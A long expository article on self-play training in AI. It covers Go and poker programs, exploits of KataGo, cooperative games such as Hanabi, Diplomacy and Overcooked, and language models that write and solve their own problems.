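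AlphaGo Zero played 25,000 games at a time, and a new network replaced the best one only if it won more than 55 per cent of 400 test games. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used the newest network, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Liu and Wang (2026) showed in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* that self-play can also work without search during training. Their program reached roughly the level of the original AlphaGo after five months of training on seven graphics processors.

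### Self-play compared with imitation

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. That version had learned partly from human games and had trained for several months. After 72 hours AlphaGo Zero beat it 100 games to 0.

For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to imitate human players, then measured how often each network's top-ranked move matched the one a professional had played.

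| Network | Professional moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days | 49.0% |
| Larger AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | 51.3% |

AlphaGo Zero predicted professionals' moves less accurately than the player trained on human games, yet it was beating that player within its first 24 hours of training. Past a certain level, matching expert moves is a poor proxy for playing well.

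This experiment compares self-play with pure imitation, so it does not show that human games are useless as a starting point. AlphaGo Master provides a better test of that, because it used the same learning algorithm but began with human games. The larger version of AlphaGo Zero beat it 89 games to 11. But Master also used board features its developers designed by hand, so the human games may not be why it lost.

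Without seeing any human games, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several joseki, the standard corner sequences that Go players study, and later favored variations that professionals had not known. *Learning to Play* remarks that this reminds Go players of their own progress. But AlphaGo Zero learned about ladders, simple chains of captures that can run across the board, only late in training, whereas human beginners learn about them early.

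Like AlphaZero, the program had some human knowledge built in. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) reports that the critic Gary Marcus objects to calling the program a blank slate for this reason. His objection does not undermine the comparison with imitation, because the human-trained network had the same design.

### Why it does not matter how people play

Chess and Go are two-player zero-sum games, and for these there is a strong theoretical reason to expect self-play to work. Let u(π, σ) be the agent's average result when it plays policy π and its opponent plays σ. In a finite game, where policies may include random choices, von Neumann's minimax theorem says that

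max over π of min over σ of u(π, σ) = min over σ of max over π of u(π, σ) = V

The number V is the value of the game. An equilibrium policy earns at least V on average against every opponent, including one who knows the policy in advance. If the players take turns going first, V is 0, so an equilibrium policy at least breaks even on average against any style of play. An agent that finds such a policy therefore needs no information about how people play.

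In rock, paper, scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. Against an opponent who always plays rock, this wins a third of the games, draws a third and loses a third, for an average score of 0, and the average is the same against any other opponent. A player who always chooses rock loses 1 point a game to an opponent who notices. A policy's exploitability is how far its average score falls below V against the opponent that does best against it. It is 1 for always playing rock and 0 for the equilibrium.

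The equilibrium policy is safe, but other policies can win more against a weak opponent. Always playing paper, for example, would win every game against an opponent who always plays rock. Knowledge of human habits therefore becomes useful again when the goal is to win as much as possible. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent trained to do this against a league of strong opponents, its own past versions and a set of deliberately flawed players modelled on common human types.

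### Going in circles

The theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but an agent may not find it by playing itself. Suppose an agent starts with rock and always trains to beat its latest version. It switches to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, and repeats this cycle forever. Each new version beats the previous one but is just as easy to beat.

Fictitious play fixes this by training each new version against the average of all the earlier ones. After one round of rock, the best reply is paper. After one rock and one paper, it is still paper. After one rock and two papers, paper and scissors are equally good. If the agent switches whenever there is a tie, it then plays scissors three times, rock three times, paper three times, and so on. The latest version still cycles through the three moves, but the average approaches an equal mix. After 9 rounds the agent has played rock,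 paper and scissors 4, 2 and 3 times, and after 99 rounds 34, 32 and 33 times. An opponent who knew these averages could win 0.11 points a game after 9 rounds and only 0.01 after 99.

Fictitious play reaches an equilibrium in any finite two-player zero-sum game if the agent finds an exact best reply each time and plays the average of its past strategies rather than the latest one. In a large game, a neural network can only approximate the best reply and the average.

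### Games shaped like spinning tops

Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly, without the circling that earlier research had led them to expect. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, suggest why. They imagine all the strategies for a game stacked from weakest to strongest. The width at each height shows how many strategies of similar strength beat one another in circles. They argue that in games people enjoy, this shape is a spinning top. It is wide in the middle because mediocre players can have many styles that counter one another, and narrow at both ends because there are few ways to play almost perfectly and few ways to lose to everyone.

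The middle can be very wide. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a circle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, each of which beats the next. In the proof, both players use their first stones to signal an identification number, which is possible because each half of the board has 180 points. They then look up the two numbers in a table fixed in advance, and one of them loses on purpose. The table can be written to produce any circle. No person would play like this, and the proof does not show that the top is narrow. The evidence that it is narrow comes from samples of about 1,000 strategies for each of several games, many of them small, such as noughts and crosses and Go on a 3 × 3 board.

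The game's shape affects how many opponents an agent needs. Czarnecki and colleagues simulated learning with a population of strategies, repeatedly replacing the oldest with one that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled through strategies without reaching the best one. Above a critical size, which differed between games, the population reached the best strategy in almost every experiment. In an artificial game where strategies beat one another in circles at every level of skill, no population was large enough to reach it reliably.

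An agent that starts at a high skill level should therefore need fewer opponents to train against. Search may have given AlphaGo Zero such a start, since it improves even a weak network's moves. Imitating people is another way to start at a higher level.

### Video games and poker

Dota 2 and StarCraft II are harder than Go in that players see only part of the map, act in real time and make thousands of decisions before anyone wins. OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for Dota 2, reached superhuman level without human demonstrations. But according to *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026), it needed a pool of past opponents and frequent rewards that its developers had designed by hand. Winning was still the goal, but people had to decide which intermediate events to reward, with all the risks of shaping. Czarnecki and colleagues note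 that human players also found ways to exploit the finished program.

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top "grandmaster" rank in StarCraft II, relied even more on extra help. It began by imitating human games, then trained in a league of main agents, "main exploiters" that looked for weaknesses in the main agents, and "league exploiters" that looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. The exploiters exposed flaws in training so that the main agents could learn to correct them, which didn't require the exploiters to be good all-round players.

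Leagues help, but they do not produce an equilibrium. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) tests several training methods by freezing each finished agent and training a new opponent to beat it. Agents from leagues and similar methods were mostly harder to exploit than an agent trained as a single player, but the new opponent eventually won more than half its games against all of them.

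Straka and colleagues show that simpler methods can also produce strong play in a real-time strategy game. In Generals.io, two players expand their armies across a partly hidden grid, and whoever captures the other's base wins. Their agent trained only against the current version of itself and received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no human games and no shaping. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it entered the public rankings and came first in all ten weekly tables over two months. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. An earlier agent from the same group, which used human games, shaping and a population of opponents, had only reached the top 25.

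The new agent still needed an easier game at the start, because random players almost never capture a distant base. The researchers first placed the bases 2 to 6 cells apart, then increased the distance in stages to between 17 and 28. They also deployed a running average of the network's weights, which consistently played better than the latest version. Generals.io is much simpler than StarCraft II, so the result does not show that AlphaStar could have done without its league. The agent's record against people also does not show how well it would play against an opponent trained to exploit it.

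Hidden information adds another difficulty. In Go, perfect play needs no randomness, but a poker player who bets only with good cards soon becomes predictable, so an equilibrium strategy has to bluff some of the time. In counterfactual regret minimisation, a program plays itself repeatedly and keeps a running total, for each decision, of how much better each alternative would have done. It then chooses the alternatives with the largest totals more often, and in two-player zero-sum games the average of its strategies approaches an equilibrium. Programs using this method have beaten professionals at two-player poker. For Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, DeepMind used a different method of approaching an equilibrium. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that DeepMind's program, DeepNash, reached the top three on the Gravon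 games website.

With three or more players, playing an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player will at least break even on average, even if the points still add up to zero. Suppose three people each show heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them 1 point. If all three toss fair coins, they are in equilibrium and each breaks even on average. But if two of them always match, the third, still tossing a coin, differs from them half the time and loses an average of 1 point a round.

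In 2019 the program Pluribus nevertheless beat professionals at six-player poker using a strategy it learned by self-play. The rules of poker forbid players to team up, and most players fold early in a hand, which may be why the missing guarantee did so little harm. Pluribus's success is good evidence that self-play works in poker, but it doesn't show that self-play works in games where players benefit from alliances.

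### Weak players that beat superhuman programs

An agent trained by self-play can have exploitable weaknesses even in Go, which should suit the method best because it has two players, clear rules and no hidden information. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, using about 14 per cent as much computing as KataGo's own training. The adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits (roughly, simulations) per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which can take more than an hour on a good home computer.

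The adversary loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones, which the adversary then surrounds and captures. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game and often falls only one move before the capture. A Go expert on the research team learned this strategy from the adversary's games and used it, without a computer's help, to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

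Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. This is a cycle near the top of the game, where the spinning-top account predicts very few. The result is consistent with the minimax theorem because KataGo had found only a policy that its own copies could not easily beat, not an equilibrium. A copy that misses the danger to its own ring also misses the chance to attack an opponent's.

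Wu offers an explanation for the misjudgement. In Go, a group of stones survives if it surrounds enough secure empty points, called "eyes". An eye is usually false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it, but this rule can fail when a group loops back on itself. Such groups are rare in self-play, so KataGo had little chance to learn the exception.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developers, who had already started a small share of its training games from positions with rings. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds of training an adversary to beat KataGo and then training KataGo to resist it. For the third, they built a new Go program with a transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's focus on local patterns caused the weakness. They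 then trained new adversaries against each program.

| Go program | Adversary's win rate | Program's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo without a defence | 97% | 4,096 |
| KataGo with ring positions added to training | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| New program with a transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences stopped the attacks the programs had trained against but not new variations, even though the differences would hardly matter to a human player. Another adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the compute used to train the program from the nine rounds, beat that program in 81 per cent of games at 512 visits. It won only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits, so the defence made attacks harder. The defence that added ring positions also failed against an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. The adversary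 using this trick won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits.

Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, since playing an identical opponent may discourage exploration, but they do not rule out a general weakness in neural networks. They suggest training with a population of strategies, as AlphaStar did, or using DeepNash's method of approaching an equilibrium, though they have not tested either in Go. Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to misjudge, but that nobody knows how to make a network fully reliable on them. KataGo has since released transformer networks. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports that they make fewer misreadings in complicated fights, but this does not show that they can resist an adversary, and the transformer that Tseng and colleagues built was also vulnerable.

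### The conditions for success

Together, these cases suggest four conditions for training an agent by self-play without human examples or ratings.

1. A program can decide the result. Even Go needs some care here, because the scoring rules people use are not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled their borders. AlphaGo Zero therefore trained under a stricter set of rules designed for computers. KataGo used the same set, and the first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained took advantage of it. It got KataGo, playing without search, to end games early while behind under those rules, and won 99.9 per cent of the time.

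2. A simulator is cheap and accurate. If a game lasts about 200 moves, AlphaGo Zero's three days of practice involved roughly 1.6 trillion simulations, far more than a physical robot could attempt. Errors in a simulator would also teach the agent to win a slightly different game. Straka and colleagues checked theirs by replaying 10,000 ranked games, and it matched the real game on every cell and every turn.

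3. There are two sides with opposed interests. Otherwise an agent may need to know how people actually behave, which is why the two-player and seven-player versions of the board game Diplomacy pose such different problems.

4. The opponents are varied enough to expose the agent's mistakes. A rising win rate against its own past versions cannot establish this, since they may all share the same blind spot. A developer can test for one by freezing the agent and training a new opponent to beat it. In KataGo's case this revealed a flaw that years of use by professionals and enthusiasts had not.

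## Self-play in games that need cooperation with people

In chess and Go, an agent that plays an equilibrium policy can ignore how people play. In a cooperative game, the players share a reward, so an agent that doesn't account for how its partner plays may earn nothing. Even when the rules define the reward clearly, self-play can produce an agent that works well only with itself.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small games to compare competition with cooperation. In both, the agent chooses its move as if the person will play perfectly, but the person makes a mistake. When they are opponents, the agent gets 7 points instead of the 3 it should have earned against perfect play. When they are partners, they each get 1 point instead of a possible 8, the worst result in the game.

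### Ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, they earn 1.0 for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they earn nothing.

Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine levers with a reward of 1.0, never the one with a reward of 0.9, because two copies of an agent can always match. The nine levers are indistinguishable, so separate training runs settle on different ones. Two agents trained apart therefore match about one time in nine and receive 0.11 on average. They would receive 0.9 if both chose the 0.9 lever, which is the only one that strangers can both single out.

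Longer training does not help, because neither copy gains by changing levers alone. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) point out that opponents in a zero-sum game keep finding new ways to beat each other, which gives them varied experience. Cooperating copies have no reason to explore once they have found a convention that works.

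Hu and colleagues' solution, other-play, trains the agent with a partner whose view of the game has been shuffled. The agent looks for the policy that maximises

average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where J is the return, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' parts of the policy, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine equal levers but cannot move the 0.9 lever. An agent that picks a 1.0 lever therefore matches its partner one time in nine, while an agent that picks the 0.9 lever always matches. In the experiment, agents trained with other-play all chose the 0.9 lever and went on matching when paired with strangers.

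Other-play assumes that the stranger has reasoned in the same way, but people often use cues from outside the game instead. If the levers had numbers, many people might choose number 1. Hu and colleagues deliberately leave such labels out. An agent could not learn from any amount of self-play which label people would favour.

### Private codes in Hanabi

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own. Together they try to play cards of five colours in the right order, for a maximum of 25 points. A player can use a hint from a limited supply to point out all the cards of one colour or rank in a partner's hand. Hints can also carry private meanings. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable.

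Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, then measured cross-play by pairing agents from separate training runs. For other-play, they shuffled the colours during training so that agents could not give any single colour a private meaning. Two of the methods also required agents to predict whether each of their cards was safe to play or discard.

| Training | Score with own training partner | Score in cross-play |
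|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-play with card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores in the middle column do not show the problem. In one failed pairing of self-play agents, one agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and the other took it to mean "play your second card". Other-play did not remove every private code, because an agent could still give all colour hints the same meaning. For example, one agent used any colour hint to tell its partner to play the fifth card.

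Twenty members of a board game club, none of them experts, then played one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, so scores with such similar agents are a poor predictor of scores with people. In an earlier study, people had averaged about 15 points with an agent programmed by hand to suit human players. Other-play therefore seems to have worked about as well with people as hand-programming, although the two studies are not directly comparable.

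### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

The board game Diplomacy provides the best evidence, because researchers used the same algorithm on a version with opposed sides and a version that needs cooperation. In the full game, seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe with 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 wins. Players write their orders at the same time. In the "no-press" version they cannot talk, so they can signal only through their orders. If the game ends in a draw, each player's score is proportional to the square of the number of centres held. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would get 66, 23 and 11 per cent of the points.

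In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without human games or reward shaping. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders in a turn, so one network proposes a few and another estimates how the game will go after each. The program looks for an equilibrium among the proposals and trains both networks on the result. It also tries changing the orders of a few neighbouring units, which can uncover good moves that the first network missed.

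In the two-player version, France against Austria, DORA played 26 games against top human players, who could first practise against it as much as they liked. It averaged 87 per cent of the points, or 78 per cent after an adjustment to reduce the effect of luck. Like KataGo, it was superhuman but exploitable, and an agent trained specifically to beat it won 90.5 per cent of their games.

The points in the seven-player game also add up to a fixed total, but players need temporary allies. If France and Germany both want to drive an enemy out of Belgium, France can attack with German support, or Germany can attack with French support. A support order works only if it exactly matches the other player's move, so they fail if both attack or both offer support. Either arrangement is stable once both players expect it, just as any lever is a good choice if the partner always picks it.

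To test DORA in the full game, Bakhtin and colleagues put one agent among six copies of another. The table shows the single agent's average score. An equal share would be 14.3 per cent. DipNet imitates human games, and SearchBot adds search to a similar imitation network. The agent in the last row used DORA's general training method but started from human games, and its proposals during training games always came from a network that imitated people.

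| Single agent | Among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | 3.2% (from a separate run) |
| Agent started from human games | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% |

DORA scored slightly less than an equal share among the SearchBots. It did better among the weaker DipNets, but SearchBot scored more than twice as much against them. Outsiders playing with six DORAs scored almost nothing, even when the outsider was a DORA from another training run. This suggests that each run reaches its own equilibrium, and that starting from human games leads to an equilibrium better suited to play with human-like players. But the scores in the last column overstate how strong each DORA is, because six copies of the same agent can work together against the seventh player.

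### Staying close to human play

The remedy is to train the agent for reward while keeping it near the way people play. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) first trained a policy τ (tau) to imitate human games. Each player in their self-play then maximised

expected reward − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

where π is the player's own policy and λ (lambda) sets the price of moving away from τ. Suppose people choose move A nine times in ten and move B once in ten, and B would earn 0.02 more on a scale where a win is worth 1. If the other players' behaviour stays fixed, the best policy multiplies the odds of B by exp(0.02/λ). With λ = 0.1 it plays B 12 per cent of the time, with λ = 0.01 it plays B 45 per cent of the time, and with λ = 0.0001 it practically always plays B.

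The formula has the same form as the objective in RLHF, but in RLHF the reward is based on human judgements of what is good. In Diplomacy the rules determine the reward, and the penalty is based on unrated examples of what people do. Even bad moves are useful examples, because the agent has to deal with its allies' mistakes.

An agent that copied people closely would repeat their mistakes, and one that expected everyone else to follow the imitation policy would prepare for blunders that real players seldom make. Bakhtin and colleagues' agent, Diplodocus, therefore trains with a mixture of players, some with a high λ, which keeps them close to the imitation policy, and some with a low one. In a real game it expects the others to come from a similar mixture, and so to play roughly as people do, but it uses a very low λ for its own moves so that it plays strongly.

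The researchers tested two versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent, and the people did not know which player was the agent. "High" and "Low" refer to the smaller of the two λ values used in training. The tournament also included BRBot, an agent trained as a best response to the imitation policy. The table also shows the agents' results in a separate test against a mixed group of other programs.

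| Agent | Score against other programs | Score against people | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 28% | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 18% | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 13% | 32 |

The ranks are based on Elo ratings and cover everyone who played at least five games. The researchers acknowledge that the tournament scores, with standard errors of 3 to 4 points, do not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people or even than BRBot. Diplodocus's lead over DORA is much clearer. The test against programs also included an agent that started from human games and then trained without a penalty. It scored 15 per cent, about half as much as Diplodocus, so starting from human games was not enough by itself.

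Three expert players reviewed games without knowing which agent had played them. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to work with, although one called Diplodocus-Low "very weak". They criticised DORA for picking fights with too many neighbours and failing to support potential allies. One said it seemed to "misjudge what humans are likely to do". But they also saw DORA make plain tactical blunders, so unfamiliar conventions probably do not explain all of its poor results.

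### Agents that stop using English

Language is also a convention. Bakhtin and colleagues say that an agent trained by self-play in a cooperative game with free conversation would almost certainly not end up using English.

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) met a version of this problem in *Deal or No Deal?*, when they trained agents to negotiate. Two players had to divide a few books, hats and balls by exchanging messages. The whole set was worth 10 points to each player, but they valued the items differently and couldn't see each other's values. If they failed to agree, both got nothing. The researchers first trained a network to imitate 5,808 conversations between people, then had copies of it negotiate with each other for points.

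When both copies learned from the results, their messages drifted away from human language, because the score counted only the deal and nothing rewarded them for staying understandable to others. To prevent this, the researchers froze one copy as a partner that still wrote like a person, and gave the learning agent one round of imitation after every four rounds of reinforcement learning. The agent could then converse with people, though it was slightly worse than before at predicting what people wrote.

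The next table shows each agent's average score. Agents with planning simulated how the conversation might continue before choosing a message.

| Agent | Score against the imitation agent | Score against people | Negotiations with people that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| With planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% |
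| With both | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised the score against the frozen partner by 1.7 points but lowered it against people, who agreed to fewer deals. The frozen partner imitated people's messages but was evidently easier to push into a bad deal. The agent with both additions outscored its human partners by 4.6 points to 4.2, though its own score was also low. Human examples kept the language readable but were a much less reliable guide to how people would respond to hard bargaining.

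### Learning to share a kitchen

Much of the research on agents that cooperate with people uses a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks in a small grid kitchen put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it for shared points. Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens and trained networks to imitate the players. They then trained an agent with one of these networks as its partner.

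Sixty people each played with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The agent that had trained with an artificial person scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens. It scored about the same as the better of them in the other two, where the artificial person imitated people poorly or training had gone badly. The self-play agents adapted poorly to people. In a ring-shaped kitchen, their play usually relied on everyone walking round in one direction, and they kept bumping into people who went the other way until the people gave up. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only one and waited beside it while the person filled the other.

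Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, got better results without imitating people. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, first trains 32 separate self-play agents and saves a copy of each before training, at half its final performance, and when fully trained. A new agent then trains with all 96 copies, which follow different conventions because they come from separate runs and vary in skill because they were saved at different stages. Because these partners no longer learn, the new agent has to adapt to them.

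In a study with 114 people, this agent scored higher than a self-play agent and an agent trained with an artificial person, and people preferred it to both. When the researchers removed the weak partners from training and used only fully trained ones, the number of soups the agent delivered with an artificial person fell from 10.6 to 4.7. Real people often stood still, which skilled self-play agents rarely do, so an agent trained only with skilled partners was unprepared for it.

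The study shows that human examples are not always necessary, but it is weaker evidence that they are not worth collecting. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen, compared with about 16 in the earlier study, so their artificial people had less to learn from. The researchers suggest combining varied partners with human-like ones. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) applies this idea with a network that learns from simulated partners to generate new ones and can then be adjusted with a small amount of human data. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) varies the partners in another way, by training them to do badly with one another so that their conventions differ.

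### Unfamiliar situations or clashing conventions?

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their result. Their artificial people behaved more randomly than self-play agents, so the agent trained with them may have benefited from seeing more situations rather than from learning about people. The researchers thought this unlikely, but guessed that self-play might do much better if the agent practised in many different kitchens.

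Two papers from 2025 support that guess. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues recorded situations that arose when separately trained agents worked together, then started further self-play from them. Each agent still trained only with itself. The table compares this method with ordinary self-play. In the last kitchen listed, only one cook can see which soup to make.

| Kitchen | Self-play: own partner | Self-play: stranger | Varied starts: own partner | Varied starts: stranger |
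|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |
| Hidden recipe | 154 | −55 | 156 | −17 |

In the three standard kitchens, much of the trouble came from unfamiliar situations, and training agents in more of these situations closed most or a good part of the gap. This weakens the case that agents need human examples in these kitchens.

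The hidden recipe is a harder problem, and more like the lever game. The cook who can see the recipe can press a button that shows it to the other cook, but pressing it loses points. Self-play agents avoid this penalty by inventing a code, such as putting a particular ingredient on the middle counter. A stranger doesn't know the code and delivers the wrong soup, which also loses points. Other-play raised the average score with strangers to only 4. Fictitious Co-Play raised it to 46, but scored only 64 even with its own training partner.

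Jha and colleagues tested the guess about many kitchens directly. Their agent trained only with itself, but in constantly changing kitchens from a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ of them. Eighty people then played with it and several other agents in two of the standard kitchens, where it had never trained. It scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play, which had trained in those kitchens, but lower than E3T, a self-play method that makes the partner's moves partly random and trains the agent to predict them. In simulated tests in 100 new kitchens, Fictitious Co-Play and E3T scored zero.

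Varied practice can replace human examples when a sensible partner is easy to recognise and the main risk is that the partner does something unexpected. An agent cannot learn from such practice which arbitrary signal people use. It needs human examples or time to work out a signal with its partner. How many examples it needs is still unclear. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) sets up a test in Hanabi with artificial partners based on a large collection of human games. It gives developers only 3,079 of those games, to encourage methods that work with few examples.

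### Partners that people like

Overcooked has a clear score, but the score does not measure everything people want from a partner. In Jha and colleagues' study, E3T earned more points, but people rated the agent trained in changing kitchens highest for cooperation. That agent bumped into people least often and was the least frustrating to play with. It may have lost points by adapting to people whose own strategy was poor. Strouse and colleagues found that people preferred an agent trained with an artificial person to one trained in a group of learning agents, even though teams with either agent delivered about the same number of soups.

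A person may also want something that the reward leaves out. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a cook who dislikes onions and fetches only tomatoes. An agent trained with Fictitious Co-Play adds onions anyway, which turns the person's tomato soup into a mixture that earns nothing. Training with more varied partners would not prevent this if they all cared only about the score. Examples of people cooking could show the agent that some of them avoid onions. A developer would probably have to ask cooks whether they would rather have a slower partner who stays out of the way.

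## Language models that set and solve their own problems

In Go, every game produces new positions to practise on, but a language model that learns from checkable answers needs a supply of problems, which people usually write. In proposer-solver training, a form of self-play, the model writes its own problems as the proposer and attempts each one several times as the solver. A check scores each attempt. The solver receives a reward for right answers. The proposer receives the most reward for problems that the solver gets right only some of the time, so it has to write harder ones as the solver improves.

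A proposer that writes impossible problems gets no reward, so the proposer and solver are not fully opposed and the game is not zero-sum. The guarantee that an equilibrium policy will at least break even on average against any opponent therefore does not apply. Whether the training works depends largely on where the correct answers come from.

### Running code to find the answer

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used the programming language Python to check the solver's answers. Their proposer writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. Suppose the program doubles every number in a list and adds up the results. For the list 1, 2, 3, the output is 12. The solver may have to predict the output from the program and the input, or find any input that produces 12, such as a list containing only 6. In a third kind of problem, the solver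 has to write the program from a description and some examples of inputs and outputs. Python then tests it on examples that the solver has not seen.

A problem counts only if the program runs without an error, avoids certain risky software packages and gives the same output twice. If s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

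With eight attempts, a problem that the solver gets right once earns a reward of 0.875, and one it gets right seven times earns 0.125. A single network sets and solves the problems, and trains on the rewards for both. The researchers gave it only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the model could have started without it.

The table shows average scores on standard coding and mathematics tests for two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. The Coder version specialises in programming. Zhao and colleagues compared their method with models that other groups had trained on human-curated problems.

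| Starting model and further training | Code | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 57,000 curated mathematics problems | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Absolute Zero | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, none | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, 22,000 curated coding problems | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, Absolute Zero | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

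Zhao and colleagues emphasise that their best model beat the best one trained on curated problems by 1.8 points (50.4 against 48.6), but the two started from different versions of Qwen. On the ordinary version, training on curated mathematics problems worked better than Absolute Zero. More surprisingly, practice on self-written coding problems raised the Coder version's mathematics score by 15.2 points, whereas models trained on curated coding problems gained 0.65 points in mathematics on average.

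### Agreement in place of truth

Most questions do not come with a program that computes the answer. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, therefore took the model's most common answer as the right one. Their method starts with two copies of a model, which they call the Challenger and the Solver. The Challenger writes a mathematics problem, the Solver answers it ten times, and a is the share of answers that match the most common one. The Challenger's reward is

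1 − 2 × |a − ½|

minus a penalty for wording that resembles other questions in the same batch. Before the penalty, a question on which five of the ten answers agree earns 1, one with seven matching answers earns 0.6, and one with ten earns nothing. After a short period of training, the Challenger writes 8,000 questions. The system keeps those with between three and seven matching answers, and the Solver trains on them, earning 1 for each answer that matches the majority and 0 otherwise. Then the cycle starts again.

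The next table compares ways of training Qwen3-4B-Base, a newer and smaller model. The general reasoning tests cover many academic subjects.

| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 26.3 |
| Questions from an untrained Challenger | 45.0 | 28.5 |
| Absolute Zero | 46.4 | 29.3 |
| R-Zero | 49.9 | 31.1 |
| Human-labelled problems | 50.6 | 32.1 |
| R-Zero and human-labelled problems together | 51.0 | 33.1 |

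These figures come from the paper's detailed results, which imply that R-Zero raised scores by 7.4 points in mathematics and 4.8 in general reasoning. The abstract gives 6.5 and 7.5. On either set, the model improved without anyone writing questions or answers for it, and came close to the result of training on human-labelled problems. A good part of the gain came from training the Challenger, since questions from an untrained Challenger helped much less.

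### What the starting model had already learned

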